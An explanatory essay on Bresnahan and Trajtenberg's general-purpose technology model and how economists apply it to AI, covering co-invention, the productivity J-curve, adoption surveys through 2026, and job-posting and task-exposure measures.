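# Bresnahan's general-purpose technology concept in the economics and forecasting of AI

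## How Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is one that is widely used, keeps improving and enables innovation in the sectors that use it. The usual examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg modelled the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Economists now use the concept to ask whether artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology, how long its gains will take to arrive and how large they will be.

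Bresnahan, an emeritus professor at Stanford, studies how businesses use computers. He and Trajtenberg were responding to a gap in growth theory. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey recount in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that most formal growth models treated technology as a single number in an equation for the whole economy's output. In such a model, a microprocessor and a kitchen gadget differ only in how much each changes that number, so the model cannot explain why a few technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth.

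### The three properties, and the electric motor

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identify general-purpose technologies by three properties. The first is pervasiveness, meaning that many industries buy the technology as an input. Transistors, for example, went first into hearing aids, soon after into radios, and later into television sets and computers. The second is ample room for technical improvement, as in Intel's successive generations of chips. The third, and the most important in the model, is innovational complementarity. When the general-purpose technology improves, its users' own research becomes more productive, and when users advance, improving the general-purpose technology becomes more profitable.

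The electric motor is an example. Motors accounted for under 5% of the horsepower in US manufacturing in 1899 and 82% in 1929, according to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. Electricity cut the energy that factories needed to drive their machines, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judged that the larger benefit was more output from the same capital and labour. Manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get this extra output.

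David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how factories switched to electric motors. Older factories carried power to their machines through heavy shafts and belts. Many owners at first added motors to this equipment, each turning a section of shafting for a group of machines. They could remove the shafts only when every machine had its own motor. Walls then no longer had to hold up overhead gear, so firms could build lighter, single-storey plants and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole factory.

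All this took decades, partly because it made no sense to scrap steam-era plants that still worked. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification together with a new labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen 50 to 70% relative to prices in a decade, and employers had begun to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer.

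Historians have doubted that the category is coherent. Bekar and colleagues quote Alexander Field's objection that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably enormous effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. But the pen is a poor counterexample to the 1992 definition, because a better pen barely helps the research of the people who use it. The cotton gin is a fair reminder that a technology can matter a great deal without being general-purpose.

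### How the model works

The model has a single supplier of the general-purpose technology and a number of application sectors, which are industries that buy the technology as an input and do their own innovating around it. The supplier sells a technology of quality *z* at a price *w*. Each application sector has its own technology level *T*, which costs *C*(*T*) in research to reach. For personal computers, *z* would include the microprocessor's transistor count and clock speed, *T* would be the effective speed of the finished machine, and *C*(*T*) would be the computer makers' research spending.

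Firms in an application sector take *w* and *z* as given and choose *T* to make this as large as possible:

π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*)

Here π is the sector's payoff before research costs. It rises with the quality of the input and falls with its price. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg then write innovational complementarity as a condition on the cross-derivative:

∂²π / ∂*z*∂*T* > 0

An increase in *T* is worth more to the sector when *z* is higher. Firms raise *T* until the last improvement brings in just what it costs. A better input, meaning a higher *z*, raises what an improvement brings in without changing its cost, so firms choose a higher *T*.

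The supplier chooses *z* and pays for the research behind it. It earns the margin between the price and its unit cost *c* on everything the application sectors buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that more advanced users have a stronger demand for quality, so the supplier's best *z* rises with each sector's *T*. A better chip prompts computer makers to do more research, and their better computers make a still better chip worth designing. As *z* rises or *w* falls, industries that could not previously profit from the technology also begin to buy it.

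The model is in equilibrium when neither the supplier nor any user would want to change its choice, given what all the others have chosen. There may be several equilibria, some with more innovation than others. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg compare the best of them with what a planner would choose for the whole group, so the shortfall they find exists even in the best equilibrium.

### Why markets innovate too little

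The shortfall has two causes. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call one the vertical externality because it runs between the supplier and its users. An advance by either side benefits both, so whoever pays for the research keeps only part of the gain.

The problem goes beyond monopoly pricing, because no simple price gives both the supplier and its users enough incentive to innovate. If the supplier charges only its unit cost, users have the right incentive, but the supplier earns nothing from research. If it could charge every customer the most that customer would pay, it would collect the full social return on its own research, but users would get nothing from theirs. Any price in between leaves at least one side with too weak an incentive. For the same reason, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were wary of then-current proposals to help chipmakers with stronger patents, protection from imports or looser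 antitrust rules. Such measures raise the return to making chips, but they also change the return to everything users invent around chips.

The horizontal externality is between the sectors that use the technology. When one sector innovates, or simply buys more, it gives the supplier a reason to improve *z*, and every other sector gets the better input without having contributed to that incentive. A large, demanding customer can therefore greatly benefit other sectors. The US Defense Department was such a customer for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was willing to pay for components well beyond what anyone could yet make. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider it a coincidence that this customer was a government, since the Bell System and IBM had much the same effect.

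Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove in their Proposition 1 that *z* and every *T* are higher at the social optimum than in the market equilibrium, and that at least as many sectors use the technology. The proof requires that the price be above unit cost and that the supplier's extra profit from a small rise in quality be no greater than the users' combined extra payoff. The second condition holds if the supplier's share of the total gain does not grow as quality improves, which they think likely but do not prove. They note that the proposition may still hold in some cases where the condition fails, but they could not work out which.

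### An example with numbers

The small example below illustrates the size of the effect with invented numbers that do not come from the paper. It uses a fixed split of the gains in place of the price.

Suppose one supplier and one user create a surplus of *z* + *T* + 0.5*zT*, where the last term is the complementarity. Research costs the supplier *z*² and the user *T*², and they divide the surplus equally. The supplier maximises half the surplus minus *z*², which gives *z* = 0.25 + 0.125*T*. Similarly, the user chooses *T* = 0.25 + 0.125*z*. Both equations hold only when *z* = *T* = 0.286.

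A planner would maximise the total surplus minus both parties' research costs. The rule becomes *z* = 0.5 + 0.25*T*, and the solution is *z* = *T* = 0.667. Net of research costs, the private outcome is worth 0.449 and the planner's is worth 0.667, so the private outcome falls about a third short of the possible gain.

Part of this loss would occur even without complementarity, because each side keeps only half of what it creates. Without the 0.5*zT* term, the private choice would be 0.25 and the best one 0.5. With the term, the private choice falls from 50% of the optimum to 43%, because each side's cut gives the other a reason to cut too. If both sides start at the optimum of 0.667 and respond in turn to their own incentives, the user first cuts *T* to 0.333. The supplier, facing a less advanced customer, then cuts *z* to 0.292, and the user responds by cutting *T* to 0.286.

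Adding a second user sector identical to the first raises *z* to 0.581 and each *T* to 0.323, because the supplier now collects half the surplus from both sectors. The original user's net payoff rises from 0.224 to 0.394 simply because another sector started buying the same input. This effect is the horizontal externality. The market's *z* is still well below the planner's choice, which has also risen, to 1.43.

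Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider whether binding contracts could help. If the supplier and one of the two users agree to maximise their joint payoff, *z* in the example rises to 0.983. Together they gain 0.288, or 0.144 each if they split it evenly, while the other user gains 0.236 without signing anything. Contracting therefore has the same problem it was meant to solve, because every sector would prefer that some other sector sign the contract.

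### Forecasting the other side's technology

In the model so far, everyone chooses only once. To capture the "too late" part of what they call "too little, too late" innovation, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add time to the model, using a framework that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole built for competing firms. The supplier and the users now take turns. The supplier releases a new generation of its technology, the users spend one period developing products around it, and the supplier then spends a period on the next generation.

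Both sides value a payoff one period away at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. Maskin and Tirole's results imply that *z* and *T* are higher at each step, and settle at higher levels, when δ is higher. When δ is zero, they settle at the same levels as in the one-shot model.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg interpret δ, which economists usually read as patience, as a measure of how well each side can forecast the other's technology. In 1991, for example, computer makers knew that Intel's 586 chip was due the following year, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the 486, so they could do some of their design work before they had the chip. The more work firms can do in advance, the shorter the effective wait between generations, and the closer δ comes to one. Firms that know nothing about the other side's plans behave as if they were short-sighted, however carefully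 they think about the future. Product announcements and standards committees therefore have an economic role, because they help each side learn what the other is planning.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg admit that δ is a shortcut for a proper model of uncertainty. Twenty years later Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, built one in which the missing knowledge appears explicitly. An inventor there expects to earn

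stand-alone value − research cost + (share × joint value × *k*)

where *k* is the probability the inventor gives to finding a partner invention that fits. If the partner invention does not exist yet and nobody has thought of it, *k* is close to zero, and a bigger share of the joint value changes nothing. Bresnahan's phrase for stronger patents in this situation is "pushing on a rope". They may even do harm, by taking returns away from later inventors, who know more.

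In the 2012 model, the application can also come before the general-purpose technology. Several industries may solve their own problems separately before someone notices the common element and sells it to all of them. The 1992 model doesn't explain where general-purpose technologies come from, because everyone in it already knows which technology is the general one.

### From the model to economic growth

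To connect all this to growth, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add up the gains from a single round of improvement, in which the supplier raises *z* and the users respond by raising *T*. Each side gains from its own advance and from the other's. There is also a joint gain, proportional to the two advances multiplied together, which would vanish if either side stood still. After converting advances into the research spending behind them, they arrive at an equation that a statistician could in principle estimate:

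productivity growth = *A* + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*U* + *b*₃(*S* × *U*) + error

*S* is the supplier's research spending, *U* is the users' research spending, and *A* is the progress that would happen anyway. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect *b*₁ to be much larger than *b*₂, because a dollar of research on the general-purpose technology benefits every sector that buys it. If they are right, two countries with the same total research budget could grow at different rates because they divide it differently.

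The product term represents the complementarity. If both research budgets double, the terms in *S* and *U* alone double but the product term quadruples, which is the source of the paper's increasing returns. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect *b*₃ to be large early in a technology's era and to shrink later, and they suggest that its shrinking would signal that the technology is ceasing to be an engine of growth. They don't derive this from the model, which requires the complementarity to be positive but doesn't specify how it changes over time. They also did not estimate the equation, and they expected difficulty in identifying all the application sectors and finding data on those sectors' research.

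The growth result is also more limited than the title suggests. The analysis is partial equilibrium, covering one technology and its users but not the rest of the economy, so a sector that expands its research never bids engineers away from another. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg infer growth from the rising earnings of the supplier and its users, assuming that together they become a large part of the economy. In the dynamic version all users move at the same moment, which leaves out the slow spread from one industry to the next that made up much of the electric motor's history. Each burst of growth needs an outside event to start it, then fades as *z* and *T* settle at their new levels.

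In later work, Trajtenberg and Elhanan Helpman modeled growth directly. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), each new general-purpose technology first draws investment into complementary inputs, and output and productivity grow slowly or even fall until enough of those inputs exist. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), sectors adopt the technology at different times, and each adoption sets off a smaller cycle of the same kind.

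Bekar and colleagues trace the prediction of this slump before the boom to assumptions added in later models, although people often credit the 1992 paper with it. In those later models, only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time, and everyone recognises it as one when it arrives. Bekar and colleagues offer the laser as a case with no slump. It meets their criteria for a general-purpose technology, with uses from astronomy to hospitals and shops, but it fitted so easily into the existing economy that its users had little to reorganise.

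## Why Bresnahan and Brynjolfsson expect AI's gains to take time

Bresnahan and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, have both argued that AI's gains will arrive slowly, like those of the electric motor and unlike those of the laser. Their main reason is co-invention, meaning the new processes, products and forms of organisation that users must invent before they benefit from a technology.

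Business computing shows how large this work can be. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) write that companies installing software to run their orders, stock and accounts almost always spend several times more on redesigning processes and training staff than on the hardware and software. They also draw on a 2003 study in which Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared changes in firms' computer investment with changes in their productivity. The benefit was small over one year, but it grew over longer periods and peaked after about seven years.

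Whole industries take even longer to change. Online shopping made up 0.2% of US retail sales in 1999, when people were already predicting it would transform the industry, and it was only approaching 10% two decades later. Retailers had to build a new distribution network, and customers had to change how they shopped.

### Bresnahan's account of AI, 2021 to 2024

Bresnahan wrote his chapter *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) before ChatGPT existed. He found two kinds of AI application in large-scale use: user interfaces and engines that match consumers with products. These already brought in hundreds of billions of dollars, but he argued that firms were adding capital to do things no employee had been doing, rather than replacing workers task by task.

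Bresnahan expected substitution to happen between whole systems of production, rather than task by task. An online store's recommendation engine, for example, takes over nobody's task, because no shop assistant ever chose a personal page of products for each of several million visitors. But a shop assistant may still lose their job if the online store as a whole draws customers away from a high-street shop. Bresnahan thought that the qualities of the product, such as the online store's wider choice, drive this kind of substitution at least as much as lower costs do.

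Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, asked what it would take for AI to spread beyond these uses. If applications as profitable as the early ones appeared throughout the economy, they would produce a growth boom. He argued that AI still needed further innovations before it could become a general-purpose technology across commerce, and that every path he could identify required digital transformation, the rebuilding of a company's operations around software and data. Because the early successes had not needed that step, the experience of the companies that led in AI is a poor guide to how long an insurer or a hospital will take to catch up.

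Bresnahan described AI use in the US economy as "extremely deep and extremely narrow" at a panel in Aspen on 19 August 2024, transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said a couple of dozen companies, including Meta and Alphabet, had stunningly impressive applications. About 6% of American companies had an AI application that management had heard of, while in the other 94% somebody was experimenting with a language model and finding it useful. Citing research on Census data by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, he added that the 6% had gone through a digital transformation before AI arrived.

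Bresnahan said AI's uses were narrow because modern AI is statistical and therefore makes errors. Companies first used it where errors do little harm. If Amazon shows a shopper four products and all are wrong, the shopper ignores them. Elsewhere, someone has to devise a way to limit the harm, and Bresnahan counted this as real invention. Carol Corrado, an economist at the Conference Board who was on the same panel, gave an example from customer service. A company loads its product manuals into a language model and trains it to pass a customer to a human expert when it finds no answer.

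Corrado also described factory systems at Siemens that at first only advised a worker to turn a dial. The company compared the advice with what workers did, and let the system turn the dial itself once the advice was right 99.9% of the time. That took years for one dial, and Bresnahan said it would take "decades" for the economy as a whole.

He did see a way for it to go faster. Personal computers were only moderately valuable until the 1990s, when graphical interfaces let almost anyone use them to reach a company's systems. Generative AI might do the same if software makers build it into the products that ordinary companies already buy. The shallow uses could then become deep ones, and this could be one of the greatest productivity revolutions ever. Corrado was more worried about data. A firm can copy a rival's software cheaply, but not so easily an application that depends on the rival's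 private data.

Bresnahan was describing AI use in the summer of 2024, so his remarks don't show what he thinks of the systems companies were using by late 2026.

### How far adoption has moved since

The 6% is now well out of date. The closest comparison is a fortnightly Census Bureau survey, which until November 2025 asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%. It reached 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

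The Bureau changed the wording of its question again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The change seems to have made little difference so far, since the figure was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% in the first with the new.

Other measures of AI use are higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that firms using AI employed 32% of workers in the winter of 2025–26, though they made up only 18% of firms, because large firms use AI more. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States,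 Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

None of these surveys counts exactly what Bresnahan counted. A firm that uses AI only to draft advertisements with a chatbot can answer yes to the Census question, but he would have put it among the 94%. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. AI use is clearly much broader than it was in 2024, but these figures don't show how much of the new use is deep.

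### The effect on jobs

At Aspen, Bresnahan said he saw only positive effects on the labour market. He was thinking of the many Americans who did badly in high school but could take responsibility for the results of their work if employers let them. Generative AI might give them access to systems that once required technical skill, which would improve both growth and the distribution of income. He was less optimistic in his 2021 chapter, where he expected AI, like earlier information technology, to move production slowly towards more capital, more skill and less labour.

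Trajtenberg, Bresnahan's co-author on the 1992 model, was less optimistic in *AI as the Next GPT* (2018). He separated human-enhancing innovations, which extend what workers can do, from human-replacing innovations, which remove the need for them. Bresnahan's example on the Aspen panel, an underused worker who gains from a tool, is human-enhancing. Michael Rosenbaum, whose company uses AI to predict job performance, gave a human-replacing example. He thought that AI would diagnose patients better than doctors and that hospitals might need fewer doctors. By Trajtenberg's distinction, AI's effect on jobs depends on which kind of application people choose to build, so predicting that the effect will be "only positive" means predicting those choices.

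Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports Census answers from November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Because these figures count firms, they could miss a shift from younger workers to older ones. Brynjolfsson found such a shift in a 2025 study, according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The study found that AI was hurting entry-level workers most, especially those aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, where it could speed up many of their tasks.

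### Four explanations for weak productivity

Brynjolfsson reached his own view of AI by trying to explain why productivity grew slowly in the 2010s while AI improved quickly. US output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Robert Solow had made a similar complaint in 1987, that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

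Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations. One is false hopes: AI may simply matter less than its enthusiasts think, as happened with nuclear power. Another is mismeasurement, since GDP omits much of what people get from smartphones and social networks without paying for it. A third is that a few firms capture the gains and waste much of them fighting for a larger share. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time, targeted advertising and automated trading, were partly ways to compete for existing money. The last explanation is that the gains are real but late, because firms need time to build up enough of the technology and develop the complementary inventions it requires.

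They preferred the explanation that the gains take time. Several studies had already found mismeasurement too small to explain the productivity slowdown, and earlier decades also had unmeasured benefits. There was evidence that the gains were concentrated, but it did not show that firms wasted enough to cancel the benefits for the whole economy. Against the explanation that hopes for AI were false, they showed that slow growth in one decade is a poor predictor of growth in the next. In US data since 1948, growth in output per hour over one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in growth over the following decade.

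They also used specific applications to argue that AI could raise productivity growth. About 3.5 million Americans drove vehicles for a living in 2016. If self-driving vehicles cut that to 1.5 million over ten years with no loss of output, annual labour productivity growth across the private economy would rise by 0.17 percentage points. Replacing 60% of the 2.2 million call-centre workers would add about another 0.1 points. A handful of such changes would noticeably raise productivity growth.

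The rest of the argument is a historical comparison. After the slow early decades of electric motors and petrol engines, US productivity growth came in two waves. It sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed again, and then averaged 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. Productivity growth in the computer era had followed the same pattern up to the slowdown after 2004, so AI might bring a second wave. The comparison is suggestive, but both cases are technologies that succeeded, and a technology that never delivers also begins with slow growth.

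### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) added that, as well as the gains being delayed, official statistics can misstate productivity while firms prepare for them. Their model, set out in *The Productivity J-Curve*, treats retraining staff or redesigning a process as producing a lasting asset. National accounts mostly leave out such intangible assets, so they count the wages and equipment that went into the work but little of what it produced.

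Suppose a firm uses 100 units of labour and equipment to produce 90 units of goods and 10 units of know-how that nobody records. Its measured productivity is 90 ÷ 100, or 0.90, although it really produced 100 units. A few years later the firm stops building know-how, and the stock it has accumulated does the work of 6 extra units of input. Output of goods rises to 106. Statisticians still count only 100 units of input, so they record productivity of 1.06.

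| Phase | Recorded input | Hidden input | Goods | New know-how | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Harvest | 100 | 6 | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Upkeep | 100 | 6 | 100 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity rises by 18% between the first two rows, while true productivity does not change. In the third row, the firm spends 6 units a year replacing outdated know-how. The hidden input and hidden output now cancel, so measured productivity is accurate again even though the firm is still making unrecorded investments. The name comes from the shape of the error, which dips and then rises.

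For growth rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the error as:

measured growth − true growth = (*rK*/*Y*) × *g*ₖ − (*zI*/*Y*) × *g*ᵢ

*K* is the stock of unrecorded capital and *r* is its rental price. *I* is new investment in that capital, *z* is the price of that investment, and *Y* is recorded output. The two *g* terms are the growth rates of the stock and of the investment. Early on, investment grows much faster than the stock, so the second term is larger and measured growth is too low. Later the first term is larger and measured growth is too high. In a made-up economy used to illustrate the formula, unrecorded investment rises for five years and then falls to zero by the twelfth. Measured growth is already too high by the fourth year, while unrecorded investment is still rising.

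Firms don't record some of their assets, which makes those assets hard to measure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer their value from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, they attribute the excess to hidden assets and the cost of putting new capital to work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) applied this method to computer hardware and software, and estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in official figures.

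The evidence for AI was more limited. US GDP growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points since the years before the 2008 recession, which reduced output in 2017 by about $107 billion. Companies' recorded investment in AI was $26–39 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that hidden investment could explain the whole shortfall only if it added $2.70 to $4.10 to each recorded dollar. They thought this was plausible for 2017 because an earlier study had found up to $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computer capital. They did not find it plausible for earlier years, when firms were spending far less on AI.

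The share-price method would also count as hidden capital any premium investors pay for a company because it has a monopoly or because they are too excited about it. That makes the method hard to rely on during a stock-market boom centred on AI.

### Has the harvest begun?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the United States was "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase". According to Ma, he reasoned that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, yet the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace. Fewer workers than expected had produced more output, which implied higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% that year, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. He added that it would take several more periods of such growth to confirm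 a trend.

Other economists disagreed about the same data. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and said only that there might or might not be a J-curve. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics agreed with Brynjolfsson, because output in information and communication technology was rising while employment there fell.

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, was closer to Slok. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026) noted that most studies of the whole economy had found limited evidence of an effect from AI. Banks were using it to review documents and check loan applications, which saved time but left the lending process as it was. She compared this to putting an electric motor into a steam-era factory and changing nothing else. But she also recalled that official figures in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in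 productivity, while later revisions showed that it had already begun.

The 2.7% is weak evidence for a harvest by itself, because output per hour can also rise when firms buy more equipment or demand recovers, and one year is a short time. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues also counts against a harvest. Nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to add 1.4% in total over the next three. That is about half a percentage point a year, while Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 was 1.3 points above the average. The survey and Brynjolfsson's figure could both be right if the gains came from a few firms. Brynjolfsson describes a small group of "power users" who have automated whole workflows, which sounds much like Bresnahan's deep and narrow pattern.

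Brynjolfsson's timing also fits poorly with his own model, in which measured growth overstates true growth only once hidden investment is growing more slowly than the stock it has built up. The share of firms using AI rose by almost half between November 2025 and November 2026, and each new user must do its own co-invention. If those firms are investing as the model assumes, the statistics could still be understating productivity.

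The evidence was no clearer by November, when Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Both effects come from spending on AI and enthusiasm for it, and could occur even if AI had made none of its users more productive. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

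### What would count against a J-curve

A J-curve can be used to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure. Weak productivity can be read as evidence of hidden investment, and strong productivity as the return on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the pessimists would be vindicated if productivity growth never picked up, but they don't say by when it should.

The model is easier to test inside firms. It holds only if firms are spending heavily on retraining and redesign, and researchers could survey them on how many hours and how much money they put into it. If firms are spending little, hidden investment can't explain weak productivity, and false hopes become the better explanation.

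Firms that started early should also pull ahead of similar firms that started late. With computers the benefit peaked after about seven years, so companies that began reorganising around generative AI in 2023 should have a clear lead by about 2030, or earlier if AI can do some of the reorganising itself. If they don't, it would be hard to argue that AI is following the same path as computers. Quick gains at firms that reorganised nothing would be much better for the economy, but they would count just as much against the J-curve, because AI would then look more like the laser than the electric motor.

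## How economists test whether AI is a general-purpose technology

Economists classed the electric motor as a general-purpose technology long after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around it. Wide use, continuing improvement and innovation by users can each take decades to appear. By then, the label is little help to a firm or government deciding how to respond to a new technology. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs in patents, job advertisements and descriptions of what people do at work.

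Economists first tested whether technologies were general-purpose by using patents. If inventors in many fields cite a patent, it probably covers something general, but citations accumulate slowly. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (2022), Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis review five patent studies. In one, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested whether electricity was a general-purpose technology by counting the citations that 1920s patents received between 1976 and 2002. In another, Bronwyn Hall and Trajtenberg found that different citation measures gave contradictory answers.

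In 2020 Sergio Petralia proposed measures that do not rely on these later citations. He measured wide use by the number of patent classes in which a technology's keywords appear, improvement by the growth in its own patents, and complementarity by the number of other classes listed on those patents. His method gives earlier answers, but patents still record invention rather than adoption, so it can miss a bank that uses machine learning to catch fraud but patents nothing.

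### Job postings

Goldfarb and colleagues used job advertisements because hiring usually comes before invention. Their data, from the company Burning Glass Technologies, covered about 202 million US postings from January 2010 to October 2019, including 4.27 million for research jobs. They studied the 21 technologies that appeared both as skills in the postings and on the "hype cycle" lists, which the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995.

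They used four measures. For wide use, they calculated a Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if a technology is equally common in every industry's postings and 1 if it appears in only one industry's postings. For continuing improvement, they used the number of research postings that mention the technology and the share of the technology's postings that are for research. For innovation by users, they calculated a second Gini coefficient from only the research postings.

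The table gives the 2019 results for six technologies, with each one's rank among 16 in brackets. CRISPR is a gene-editing tool.

| Technology | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5) | 19,772 (1) | 13.0% (4) | 0.60 (1) |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3) | 11,274 (2) | 1.9% (13) | 0.63 (2) |
| Robotics | 0.57 (2) | 6,405 (3) | 6.1% (7) | 0.64 (3) |
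| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1) | 6,354 (4) | 1.6% (14) | 0.74 (5) |
| CRISPR | 0.95 (15) | 2,609 (5) | 71.1% (1) | 0.90 (11) |
| Quantum computing | 0.95 (16) | 378 (13) | 5.9% (8) | 0.95 (15) |

Machine learning is the only technology in the top five on every measure. But the ranking leaves out five related technologies that often appear in the same job postings: business intelligence, big data, data mining, data science and natural language processing. Data science had more research postings than machine learning, and three of the five had research postings spread more evenly across industries than machine learning's. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore conclude that the whole cluster, more than machine learning alone, is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology.

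A low rank is weaker evidence than a high one. Machine learning would not have stood out in 2010, when it appeared in only 7,255 postings and had a Gini coefficient of 0.78. In 2019, the weakest of the six data technologies was natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT three years later.

Goldfarb and colleagues checked their measures by applying a version of Petralia's method to 20 of the technologies. Technologies with job postings in more industries also had more patents, in more patent classes. The job-posting measures predicted the number of patents five years ahead, even after controlling for earlier patents. They were worse at predicting the number of patent classes, which is closer to what "general-purpose" means. Only the spread of research postings clearly helped predict that number.

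Agreement between two indirect measures is also weak confirmation, because economists have no settled list of recent general-purpose technologies to test either against. Goldfarb and colleagues stress that they can rank technologies but can't say how high one must score to count as general-purpose. Their closest benchmark is telecommunications, which other studies class as general-purpose, but it was already mature in 2010.

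The research measures also have problems. A job posting counted as research if it asked for skills in research methodology or in laboratory, medical or clinical research, which probably favours the life sciences over software. Researchers may also use a tool without improving it, as most users of microscopes do. Research postings in many industries suggest that users are innovating, but they don't show that better machine learning makes this research more worthwhile, as the 1992 model requires.

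### Exposure to language models

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked how much of people's work a language model could speed up. The title puns on "generative pre-trained transformer", the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. The team started from O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks.

A task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Raters labelled a task "directly exposed" if ChatGPT or a similar tool could do this alone. They used a separate label if the model would need extra software built around it. The raters included the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, using slightly different instructions.

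Eloundou and colleagues use three different weights for tasks that need extra software. For example, a job with 20 tasks might have 3 that are directly exposed and 6 that need extra software. The job is 15% exposed if those 6 tasks count for nothing, 30% if each counts as half a task, and 45% if they count in full. The human raters' averages across real occupations were similar, at 14%, 30% and 46%.

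In the best-known results, which use the middle method, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

The evidence for complementary innovation comes from comparing task exposure with and without added software. About 15% of all tasks were exposed with a language model alone. With added software, the share rose to 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues argue that a model whose usefulness depends so heavily on products built around it will lead other people to invent those products. But the raters judged whether such software could exist, so the gap measures the room for co-invention rather than how much had taken place. The researchers relied on existing literature about AI for evidence of continuing improvement, so the ratings directly test only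 how widely the models could be used.

*GPTs are GPTs*, in the shorter version *Science* published in 2024, estimates that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by a language model with a simple interface. The share rises to just over 46% with current and likely future software. The closest figures in the 2023 preprint are the human raters' estimates of 3% and 49% of workers. The preprint's 19% is not comparable to the 46% because it gave only half weight to tasks that needed extra software.

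These percentages are based on rough ratings. Humans and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but because each put only about 15% of tasks in that category, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by choosing that many at random. Agreement exceeded chance by more when the raters also counted tasks that needed extra software.

Exposure is also different from job loss. Human raters judged interpreters and translators the most directly exposed occupation, with 76.5% of their tasks affected. A translator who works twice as fast might translate twice as much, charge less or lose the job, and the exposure score would be the same in each case. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast that draws on the same research, estimates that AI could entirely perform only about 1% of jobs without significant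 oversight.

Exposure also does not show whether anyone has adopted the technology. Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025) built similar scores for companies in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, but these do not measure use either.

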